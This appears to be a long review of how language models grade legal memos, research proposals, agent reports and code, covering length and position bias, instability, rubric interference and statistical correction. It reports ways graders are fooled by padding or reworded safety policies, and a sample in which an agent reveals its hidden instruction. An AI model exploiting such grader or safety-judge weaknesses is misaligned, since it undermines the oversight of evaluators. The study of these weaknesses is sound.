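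Nagl adds that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers, and that real answers differ in which legal issues they address, a difference rubrics are good at detecting. In the experiment, all six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but vague. Yang and colleagues also tried setting some qualities high and others low, and GPT-5.4 still followed the intended order more often when comparing pairs (58%) than when scoring with rubrics (45%). They did not repeat this test with lawyers.

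### The better answer was nearly always longer

The intended order of the answers was almost the same as their order by length. The answer from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order more often than any lawyer in the study.

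To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. They kept the excellent answer in each pair and had Claude write a new version of the other, longer than the excellent answer by about as much as the original had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the other had 1,000, the new version had about 3,000. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% of these pairs to 43.7% when the lengths were reversed.

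A simple model divides the original preference into a part due to length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q:

before the reversal: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
after the reversal: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

The solution is L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. Length accounts for about two-thirds of the preference, and the excellent answer would win 57% of the time against a rival of equal length. The estimate is imprecise, and length's share could be anywhere from 43% to 94%.

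A win rate of 57% is not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 57% comes from a small group of lawyers and longer answers can also earn more points on a rubric. Still, much of the advantage of pairwise choices in this experiment may come from the lawyers' preference for longer answers.

That preference may have been right, because the model used the extra words to write more legal analysis, some of which may have made the new rivals better answers than the originals. The size of the difference in length also mattered little in the original comparisons. Lawyers favoured the higher level in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7% of those with the largest.

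The seven lawyers with at least 20 years in practice followed the intended order least, favouring the higher level in 55.7% of their pairwise choices and 50.6% of their rubric comparisons. Seven is too few to be sure, but senior lawyers may not value what Claude writes when told to be excellent.

### The same test with model graders

The researchers also had eight models grade the answers, and all eight followed the intended order more often when comparing answers in pairs than when scoring them with rubrics. The table shows how often the lawyers and five of the models favoured the higher level.

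| Grader | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

The result doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.8 is a better judge of legal work than the lawyers. Always choosing the longer answer would have scored 99.3%, and only the lawyers repeated the test with reversed lengths. Claude Opus 4.8 may also apply the same standard for an excellent memo as its predecessor. Self-preference, which is stronger in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading, doesn't explain the result, because the same model wrote both answers in every pair.

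GPT-5.4's rubric scores were worse than guessing. Pooled by task, they had a rank correlation of −0.25 with the intended order, compared with 0.42 for its pairwise choices. The penalties were largely responsible:

| Level | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Better answers earned more points but also lost more, probably because they were longer and contained more statements to penalise. GPT-5.4 scored the excellent answers above the intermediate ones on 37% of tasks with deductions and 83% without them. The lawyers' deductions had no such effect. Either GPT-5.4 penalised too much, or the lawyers missed errors in the few minutes they spent on each answer. A developer whose grader scores weak answers above strong ones should look at the positive and negative points separately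 before discarding the rubric.

If a grader is to replace lawyers, its agreement with the lawyers' rankings matters more than its agreement with the intended order. GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with the lawyers' at 0.38 for pairwise choices and 0.20 for rubrics. GPT-5.4 mini did better, at 0.61 and 0.24. The agreement on rubrics is weak partly because the lawyers agreed only moderately with each other when they scored the same answer.

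### Reasons that a candidate can contest

Nagl calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics, but only for ranking answers by quality. In other studies in Nagl's review, pairwise ranking of essays was more accurate than absolute scoring and less vulnerable to phrases designed to fool any grader.

Nagl objects that a ranking doesn't show whether an answer met a requirement. One BigLaw Bench task is to identify the form a company must file for a proxy statement when a proposal is contested. If two answers both name the wrong form, a lawyer can still reasonably prefer the clearer one, but a client who relies on it will file the wrong form.

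With a ranking, people whose answers lose also have nothing specific to dispute. German examination law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, and courts check whether an examiner marked a defensible solution as wrong. A candidate who fails a criterion can point to the passage that meets it, but a rank of 40th out of 100 doesn't identify a criterion to contest, and the same exam might have come 20th in a weaker year.

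Written criteria make grading errors easier to contest but do not prevent them. Nagl describes a Polish study of the exam for a procurement appeals board, in which a model grader had both the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The grader gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

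A grader can also compare two answers using a rubric. On four US law school exams, this method agreed with the professors' grades about as well as ordinary rubric grading did. Nagl suggests another variant, in which the grader compares each answer with fixed examples and gives a reason for every criterion, but nobody has tested it on legal answers. Nagl develops rubric graders and acknowledges that this may bias the review.

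Yang and colleagues also recommend rubrics when someone needs to know what an answer got wrong, so the disagreement with them is smaller than it looks. Their results give good reason to use pairwise comparisons for choosing between two versions of a model, but only weakly support using them to decide whether a memo is fit to send.

### Swapping and padding

Model graders that compare answers have two well-known biases. *Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. An evaluator can detect it by swapping the two answers and asking again. *Length bias* is a tendency to favour longer answers even if the extra text adds nothing. An evaluator can test for it by padding an answer without improving it.

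Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured position bias and length bias in their 2023 paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which did much to popularise model graders. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases when the order of the two answers was swapped. To test for length bias, the researchers took answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of it. GPT-4 preferred the padded answer about 9% of the time, compared with about 91% for GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model.

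Position bias persists in much newer models. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models estimated the probability that experts preferred one research proposal to another. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the estimates by up to 25 percentage points. The usual remedy is to average the estimates from the two orders. For example, if a model gives proposal A a 60% chance when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, the average is 47.5%, which narrowly favors B.

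Averaging both orders removes a constant preference for one position, but it can't improve the grader's judgment. Even after averaging, Baig and colleagues found that models whose estimates changed more when the order was swapped agreed less with the experts. Evaluators can therefore use the size of this change as a simple warning that a grader is doing the task poorly.

JudgmentBench measures the influence of length less directly. Yang and colleagues predicted each choice from surface features alone, such as word count, sentence length and number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, they scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4 mini's choices, 0.67 for the lawyers' and 0.57 for GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 seems to depend less on these features than the lawyers did. But the longer answers were also meant to be better, so a good judge's choices would have been somewhat predictable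 too. The reworded list is a cleaner test because the padding can't contain new analysis.

### Research proposals that experts barely agree on

Comparing answers is harder still when experts disagree about what is good. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for research on AI safety. From a group of ten experienced researchers, four scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, the preferences implied by their scores agreed only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After the discussions, preferences held with strong confidence matched those of researchers from the other pair 68% of the time.

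The researchers sometimes disagreed because one of them had misread a proposal (17% of the causes in the transcripts). More often, they disagreed about whether a technique would work (23%) or how much weight to give importance, novelty and feasibility (21%), which more careful reading would not settle.

The final benchmark, TASTE, contains 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested in August 2026, matched the researcher's preference in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

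These figures are imprecise. With 92 pairs, a model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only just above chance. The human figure is also an estimate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew one score for each proposal from the researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and checked which score was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

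Comparing proposals had little advantage over scoring them here. Fable 5 ordered 58% of pairs correctly when it scored each proposal separately and 60% when it saw both. The experts' preferences also came from separate scores, which may have favoured separate scoring by the model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the large advantage of comparisons in JudgmentBench will appear elsewhere.

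Each proposal answered a question, and the instructions told graders not to focus on how well it did so. When both proposals answered the same question, the models often focused on this anyway, which caused some of their errors. Removing the question raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5's accuracy was 69%.

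A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More time might improve both scores, so the gap could shrink or grow.

*InsightPro* (2026) reports a much better result for a model grader. Three experts and GPT-6 Astra scored 72 research ideas on six dimensions, such as novelty and soundness. The model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59 on average, and the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the model and an expert would put about 70% of pairs in the same order. These ideas came from six different systems, so they may have varied more in quality than the TASTE proposals, which all came from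 one process that had already filtered out weak ones. That filtering probably left finer differences to judge.

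## Agents' reports and code checked criterion by criterion

Experts may agree on whether a report contains a required table even when they disagree on which research proposal is better, because single criteria leave less room for taste. But criteria get harder to check as the work gets longer. An AI agent may write a report of many pages, or spend hours reading files, editing code and running programs, and the evidence for one criterion can be anywhere in the report or the record of the agent's work.

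*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often graders get such verdicts right. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, pairs 2,458 criteria with fixed pieces of work. Of these criteria, 1,615 apply to research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (word fragments). The other 843 apply to the full records of coding agents, including tool calls and their results, which average 49,400 tokens.

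### How people set the reference verdicts

RuVerBench takes its criteria from four existing benchmarks with human-validated rubrics. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify. For example, "Use the most up-to-date information" has no definite answer unless the task fixes a date. They also dropped criteria that combine several independent conditions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders often misjudge such criteria, so RuVerBench is probably easier to grade than many rubrics in use.

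A hired team and an internal group then each judged every criterion, without seeing the other's verdicts or any grader's. They were told to accept different wording but to mark a criterion "met" only if there was positive evidence for it. For example, an agent's plan to run a test did not count as running it. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the criteria (kappa 0.81), and Peng and colleagues settled the rest by checking the evidence again. The work took about 500 hours. If both groups made the same mistake, it remains in the reference verdicts.

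### How the graders did

The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over four categories of criteria. Guessing would score 50.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
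| People (average of both groups) | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models grade almost as well as the human graders, even though the humans' verdicts helped set the reference. Smaller models do well on reports but fall far behind on coding records. The companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Even with 89.4% accuracy, many of GPT-5.4's "not met" verdicts could be wrong, because the coding agents had met 698 of the 843 criteria. If GPT-5.4 misjudged 10.6% of both the met and the unmet criteria, it would wrongly reject about 74 and rightly reject about 130, so more than a third of its "not met" verdicts would be wrong.

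Peng and colleagues give a condensed example of a typical error. A coding agent has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule to the user. When the user asks it to paste a payment key from a file, the agent refuses and explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is that the agent must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The grader answered "met" because the agent had kept the key secret, even though the agent had told the user about the rule. The grader apparently rewarded good behaviour in general instead of applying the criterion.

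Graders also make the opposite mistake and add requirements. One report described a GitHub filter that catches copied public code, and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the report because it didn't call the filter a necessary safeguard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 often made different mistakes. The average overlap was only 16% on reports and 21% on coding records, so a panel of different models might help.

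For code, unit tests provide an outside check on whether scores based on such verdicts are useful. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore a project before the change and write criteria worth 1 to 3 points each. A grader then scored each proposed change by reading it, without running the code. The researchers tested the method on 400 SWE-bench Verified tasks for which they had both passing and failing solutions. A passing solution scored higher than a failing one for the same task about 83% of the time. Grading cost half a cent per solution. Some disagreements between the scores and the tests came from faulty tests, which OpenAI's audits had also found, and others from defects the grader had missed that stop the code from running.

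### Strict prompts and crowded ones

Peng and colleagues also tested different grading prompts, using six graders and a fifth of the benchmark. On coding records, a strict prompt that required explicit and complete evidence raised the score of Qwen 3.5 27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. On reports, neither the strict prompt nor a more flexible one changed any score by more than 4 points.

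They conclude that weaker graders are more sensitive to the prompt, but the evidence is weak. Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six graders on coding records and still lost 9 points. The coding sample also contains only about 29 unmet criteria, so one changed verdict on an unmet criterion moves the score by 1.7 points on average.

Putting several criteria into one call saves money because the grader reads the work only once. On reports, graders lost at most 6.5 points this way and sometimes did better. On coding records, every grader did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than 20 points. GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five criteria. That would put it below guessing if it started near its usual 81%, so the exact sizes of the drops are doubtful. Still, the decline is clear enough to justify separate calls for long records. RAND's larger models gained nothing from separate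 calls, but most of the answers they graded were much shorter.

### What a majority vote can repair

An evaluator can also ask the same grader several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose the grader has an 80% chance of being right each time, and its errors are independent. A majority of three is right if all three verdicts are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

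If a grader has an 80% chance of being right on each criterion, taking the majority of three independent votes raises its accuracy to 89.6%. Voting doesn't help if the grader is always right on 80% of the criteria and always wrong on the other 20%, for instance because it misunderstands them. Its accuracy stays at 80% because it makes the same errors in every vote. If the grader has only a 40% chance of being right on some criterion, voting lowers its accuracy there to 35.2%.

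Real graders make both kinds of error. In RuVerBench, three votes raised scores on coding records by 0.4 to 3.3 points and changed scores on reports by less than 1 point. Further votes added little for most graders. GPT-oss-120B gained 0.6 points on coding records with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. Across nine runs, this grader was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the coding criteria. On those criteria, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5%, and a majority of seven 2.4%.

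Three to five votes are therefore a reasonable limit. Fixing the remaining errors requires better criteria, a different grader or a statistical correction based on human verdicts.

### Asking the same grader again

Voting can change a result only if the grader's verdicts vary, and on narrow criteria they vary little. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers about code five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 graded code changes five times against criteria written by two models. Its verdict varied on 2% of the criteria from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 9% of those from the weaker Qwen3 32B. Each of the last two figures is based on only 100 criteria, but it makes sense that clearer criteria produce steadier verdicts.

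Small rates of instability add up over a whole rubric. If each criterion has a 2% chance of being unstable, a rubric with 20 criteria has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one unstable criterion. At 9% per criterion, the chance is 85%.

Total scores can therefore change more often than single verdicts. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), four OpenAI models each graded the programming homework of 23 students five times. With GPT-4.1, 15 students got the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than 1 point. With GPT-5, only 3 students got the same total every time, and one student's total varied by 5 points. GPT-4.1 was probably more consistent because it ran at temperature zero, a setting that the GPT-5 version in the study did not allow.

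Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee consistent judgments either. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same model version at temperature zero. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because most of the changes cancelled out. This instability is acceptable to an evaluator who needs only the overall score, but not to a developer who uses each outcome as training data.

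Verdicts can also vary because the grader lacks the evidence it needs. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes three gradings of 242 spreadsheets that GPT-6 Astra produced. When the files contained formulas but no calculated values, 14.5% to 16.5% of the pass-or-fail verdicts changed between gradings. In one case, the grader read the formulas as correct and gave 4 out of 4. Calculating the values in Excel improved this grade more than another vote would have, because the grader then named two errors and gave 2.7 under the same rubric.

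A more consistent grader isn't always a better one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a small Llama model repeated its exact score 97.3% of the time and a small Qwen model 92.3%, but the Qwen model's scores agreed better with people's.

### When the other criteria change the verdict

A grader that gives the same verdict on a criterion every time may give a different one when the prompt includes other criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this *rubric interference*. The researchers had open-weight models grade HealthBench answers twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with up to ten criteria per call.

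Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of the criteria. But all of its verdicts matched for only 36% of the conversations, since one change among ten breaks the match. Variation between reruns can't explain this, because every model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when it was given the same prompt again. The test set has only 50 conversations, so the 36% is imprecise, but two larger sets of questions showed the same problem. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones from other conversations also changed verdicts.

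Judging criteria together can change the individual scores without changing the total. In one example, Qwen3 14B graded an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics that was plausible but cited no source. When it judged each criterion separately, it gave the answer 3 out of 5 for understanding the question, 3 for factual support and 4 for readability. When it judged all three together, it gave 4, 2 and 4, so the total was 10 both times. The grader noted that the concept was accurate but lacked a citation when it judged factual support alone, but wrote that there was no factual evidence at all when it judged the three criteria together.

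The researchers treat the separate verdicts as the standard and train the grader to reproduce them when it sees all the criteria at once. The training raised the share of answers with fully matching scores from 22% to 59% for Qwen3 8B on scientific questions, but made no difference for Qwen3 32B on HealthBench.

Judging criteria separately is not always better, however. Before this training, Qwen3 8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of the HealthBench criteria when it judged them together and on 72.9% when it judged them separately. Qwen3 32B agreed more often when it judged them separately, at 83.0% compared with 81.5% together. GPT-4.1 is an imperfect standard, but these results suggest that related criteria sometimes give a grader useful context. An evaluator who compares two systems should at least use the same criteria in the same order for both.

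### When only the wording changes

Safety graders read a record of an agent's actions together with a written policy and decide whether the agent behaved safely. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote the policies without changing what they required. Some rewrites replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", some rearranged the sentences, and others moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators checked that each rewrite kept the same scope, exceptions, strictness and burden of proof.

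Some verdicts would have changed anyway, so Weng and colleagues also reran the original prompt at temperature zero and subtracted:

excess changes = share of verdicts that change after the rewrite − share that change on a simple rerun

The four main graders were small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The excess was 9.1 percentage points for the worst combination of grader and rewrite. Moving the exceptions caused the most trouble for three of the four graders.

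A grader could pass this test by ignoring the policy, so Weng and colleagues also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one. This changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, nearly all of them from "unsafe" to "safe", as it should, so the verdicts clearly depended on the policy. Weng and colleagues go too far when they say that graders react to meaningless rewrites about as strongly as to real changes of policy, since even the largest excess is less than a third of the smallest real effect.

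The changes on clear cases are more worrying. Weng and colleagues called a case clear if human annotators gave it the same label under a strict and a lenient standard. Depending on the grader, 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear cases whose policy had only been reworded. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess changes, although 31% of its few changes were of this kind. Half of the main sample was ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the benchmark it came from, so graders probably change fewer verdicts in ordinary use.

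General quality criteria may be even more sensitive to wording. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared reusable rubrics from six methods. A grader scored answers from 0 to 10 with the original criteria and again with paraphrases. Even for the most stable method, the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.70.

### Clues in the criteria themselves

A criterion's wording alone can also indicate the likely verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, grade answers to HealthBench questions. They then trained a simple classifier to predict its verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the conversation or the answer. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing would give 0.50.

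This does not prove that the grader ignored the answers, because even a perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable. A classifier can learn which kinds of criteria answers usually meet. For example, most answers to a medical question probably recommend seeing a doctor, and few give the exact dose of a rare drug.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore tested whether the grader's verdict depended on the answer. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that did not. The grader judged both answers correctly in 37.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44% of the pairs and got both wrong in 18%. The researchers inspected the answers, but some may still not have met or violated the criterion as intended. Even so, the grader was plainly poor at distinguishing answers that met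 a criterion from answers that did not.

They also reversed the meaning of criteria and kept the answers fixed. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. This is weaker evidence, because an unchanged verdict can be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics meets neither "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" nor its reversal, "States that antibiotics treat viral infections", so "not met" is right both times. Most of the unchanged verdicts were "not met" both times. The grader is also old and small, and current models may do much better.

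The finding matters for agreement figures whichever explanation is right. Suppose half of the criteria are easy and 90% of answers meet them, while the other half are hard and only 10% do. A grader could mark every easy criterion met and every hard one not met without reading a single answer. Its accuracy, macro-F1 and balanced accuracy would all be 0.90 and its kappa would be 0.80, so it would score well even on the measures that give low scores to a grader that always says "met".

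An evaluator can detect it by training a classifier on the criteria alone and seeing how much better the grader does. A more direct test is to give the grader one criterion and several answers, only some of which meet it, and check whether the grader can tell them apart. The grader in the example would score no better than chance on that test.

### Verdicts tied to quotations

One way to make a grader attend to the answer is to demand a quotation for its verdict. RULERS, the system from Hong and colleagues that stores a fixed checklist, does this in three steps:

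1. A model turns the human rubric into a checklist of 20 items and specifies what evidence each one needs. A claim needs a quoted sentence, the development of an argument needs a passage from a paragraph, and overall flow needs a short diagnosis with supporting quotations.
2. A program numbers the sentences of the text. The grader rates every item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and gives the quotations with their sentence numbers. The program checks that each quotation really occurs where the grader says it does. Invalid quotations lower the reliability of the result.
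3. The program combines the ratings into scores for qualities such as evidence and organisation. A regression, fitted to 200 texts that people have scored, converts these into a final score on the human scale.

In one student essay, the writer urges people to join a programme that ships animals to countries damaged by war. The grader gave 2 points for using evidence from the source, quoting "It made me more aware of people of other countries and their needs." It gave 1 point for explaining how the evidence supports the argument. All eight pieces of evidence passed the check. The essay got 4 out of 6 for its position, 4 for evidence, 3 for organisation and 3 for language. The regression converted these into a 4, the same as the human score.

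Hong and colleagues removed one part at a time to measure its contribution, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. On such essays, the quadratic weighted kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.68 without the quotations, to 0.68 without the fixed checklist, and to 0.66 without the final matching to the spread of human scores. On three other datasets, removing the quotations lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05. Agreement fell in every test, but most of the drops are no larger than the margin of error, so the quotations plausibly improve accuracy, but this is not yet established.

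The comparison with simpler methods also has a weakness. The regression in RULERS uses the length of the essay as well as the grader's ratings, whereas the adjusted versions of the other methods use only their final scores. If people give longer essays higher marks, some of RULERS' advantage comes from using essay length.

RULERS seems to reduce sensitivity to wording. When Hong and colleagues paraphrased the rubrics or reversed their order, its agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable, while agreement tended to change more for methods that rely more directly on the rubric's text. RULERS used about 4,800 tokens per essay, compared with 1,400 for asking for a score directly.

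Quotations are most useful for catching verdicts that credit an answer with something it never says, the other common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the answer but can't determine whether they satisfy the criterion. A person can make that judgment much faster from the quotation than by searching 49,000 tokens.

When a criterion forbids something, a quotation can show only that the criterion was violated. For example, the agent that refused to reveal the payment key should not have mentioned its hidden rule. To check this, the evaluator can ask the grader to quote any passage that mentions the rule, and mark the criterion as met only if the grader finds none.

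## Correcting a pass rate for the grader's mistakes

Quotations expose some wrong verdicts, but others will remain. An evaluator who knows how often the grader is wrong can still estimate the true pass rate, much as epidemiologists estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

### Google's three-part audit

In October 2026 Google published advice on auditing model graders, which Lagonsin (2026) summarises in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google first recommends grading the same answers several times and measuring how much the scores vary. It treats large swings as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous, but they can have other causes. For example, the grader lacked the evidence it needed for the spreadsheets without calculated values.

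The second part is to compare the grader's verdicts with those of human experts, using a chance-corrected measure such as kappa so that a lenient grader doesn't look accurate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders from nine providers. On MT-Bench, plain agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement. Some graders were stable but biased.

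The third part is to use several graders. Each can judge a single criterion, so that neat formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Google also recommends having at least two different models judge the same answer, because growing disagreement between them can reveal a problem before anyone has looked. But two models that make the same mistakes, as Kohli's graders often did, will keep agreeing. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) proposes discounting graders whose verdicts are highly correlated.

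After this audit, an evaluator knows roughly how good the grader is, but the pass rate still contains the grader's mistakes.

### From the observed rate to the true one

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. *Sensitivity*, s, is the share of true passes that the grader marks as passes. *Specificity*, c, is the share of true failures that it marks as failures. If p is the true pass rate, the grader's passes consist of the true passes it recognises and the true failures it misses, so the observed pass rate is

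q = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Model A's true pass rate is 60% and model B's is 50%.

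Observed rate for A: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%
Observed rate for B: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%

The grader's mistakes shrink the gap between the two pass rates from 10 points to 7. The correction restores the 10-point gap, giving pass rates of (0.62 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 60% and (0.55 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 50%.

The denominator, s + c − 1, is known as *Youden's J* and equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the grader has the same error rates on both models, the observed gap in pass rates is the true gap times J.

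The grader in this example overstates true pass rates below 67% and understates those above it. A model with a true pass rate of 90% would appear to pass 83% of the time.

Real graders can be much worse. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes graders that accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught less than 25% of bad ones. With s = 0.96 and c = 0.25, models that are right 70% and 50% of the time would get observed rates of 90% and 86%, shrinking the gap between them from 20 points to 4.

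### Each model needs its own error rates

Now suppose the grader favours model B, for example through self-preference, and its specificity falls to 0.65 on B's answers. B's observed rate becomes

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 62.5%

so B overtakes A. An evaluator who measured the grader's error rates on A's answers and used them for both models would correct B's rate to (0.625 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 60.7%, which still puts B ahead. Only the rates measured on B's own answers give the right result, (0.625 + 0.65 − 1)/0.55 = 50%.

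Lee and colleagues assume that a grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled sample and on the test. If so, an evaluator can measure them once and reuse them for every model, which saves a lot of labelling. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. Fiedler had two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judge answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro. That test has an answer key, so the true difference between the two models was known.

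| Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in points | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts of Mistral Large | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Raw verdicts of Gemma 4 31B | −3.8 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −5.7 | −21.8 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was better than Qwen, but both graders scored it far lower, and the shared correction made the error larger. The 95% confidence intervals for all eight estimates excluded zero, so each estimate would have looked like a clear win for Qwen.

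The graders were much worse at judging Gemma 3's biology answers than Qwen's. On Gemma 3's answers, J was 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Favouritism can't be the whole reason, because Gemma 4 also underrated Gemma 3, a model from its own family.

Such mismatches cause larger errors when J is low, because the correction divides by J. Suppose an evaluator's figure for specificity is off by 5 points and half of the answers are true failures. The error in the numerator is 2.5 points, which becomes 3.6 points when divided by a J of 0.7 and 12.5 points when divided by a J of 0.2.

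Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the two values differ. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. Even so, using the shared correction in mathematics made one model appear better when the two were really tied.

### How many labels it takes

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, experts have to label a sample of answers that the grader has also judged. A small sample leaves both figures uncertain, and the uncertainty carries over to the corrected pass rate. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

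[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

where n is the number of answers in the test, m₀ the number of labelled failures and m₁ the number of labelled passes. The margin of error is about twice the square root of the variance. The first term shrinks as the grader judges more answers, which costs little. The other two shrink only if experts label more answers.

An evaluator can also combine the grader's verdicts with the labels in a different way. The method PPI++ (short for prediction-powered inference) starts from the experts' own pass rate on the labelled sample and adjusts it:

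estimate = experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on the test − grader's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose experts pass 58% of 200 labelled answers by model A, and the grader passes 60% of the same answers but 62% of the test. The sample was apparently a little harder than the test, so the method raises the experts' pass rate by a fraction λ of the 2-point difference. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 58 + 0.6 × 2 = 59.2%. The method chooses λ to minimize the variance of the estimate. The worse the grader, the closer λ is to zero, and with a useless grader the estimate is the experts' pass rate.

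The table shows the results of these formulas for model A, with 1,000 answers in the test and a separate random sample for the experts. The margins are in percentage points.

| Labelled answers | Standard correction | Experts' labels alone | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
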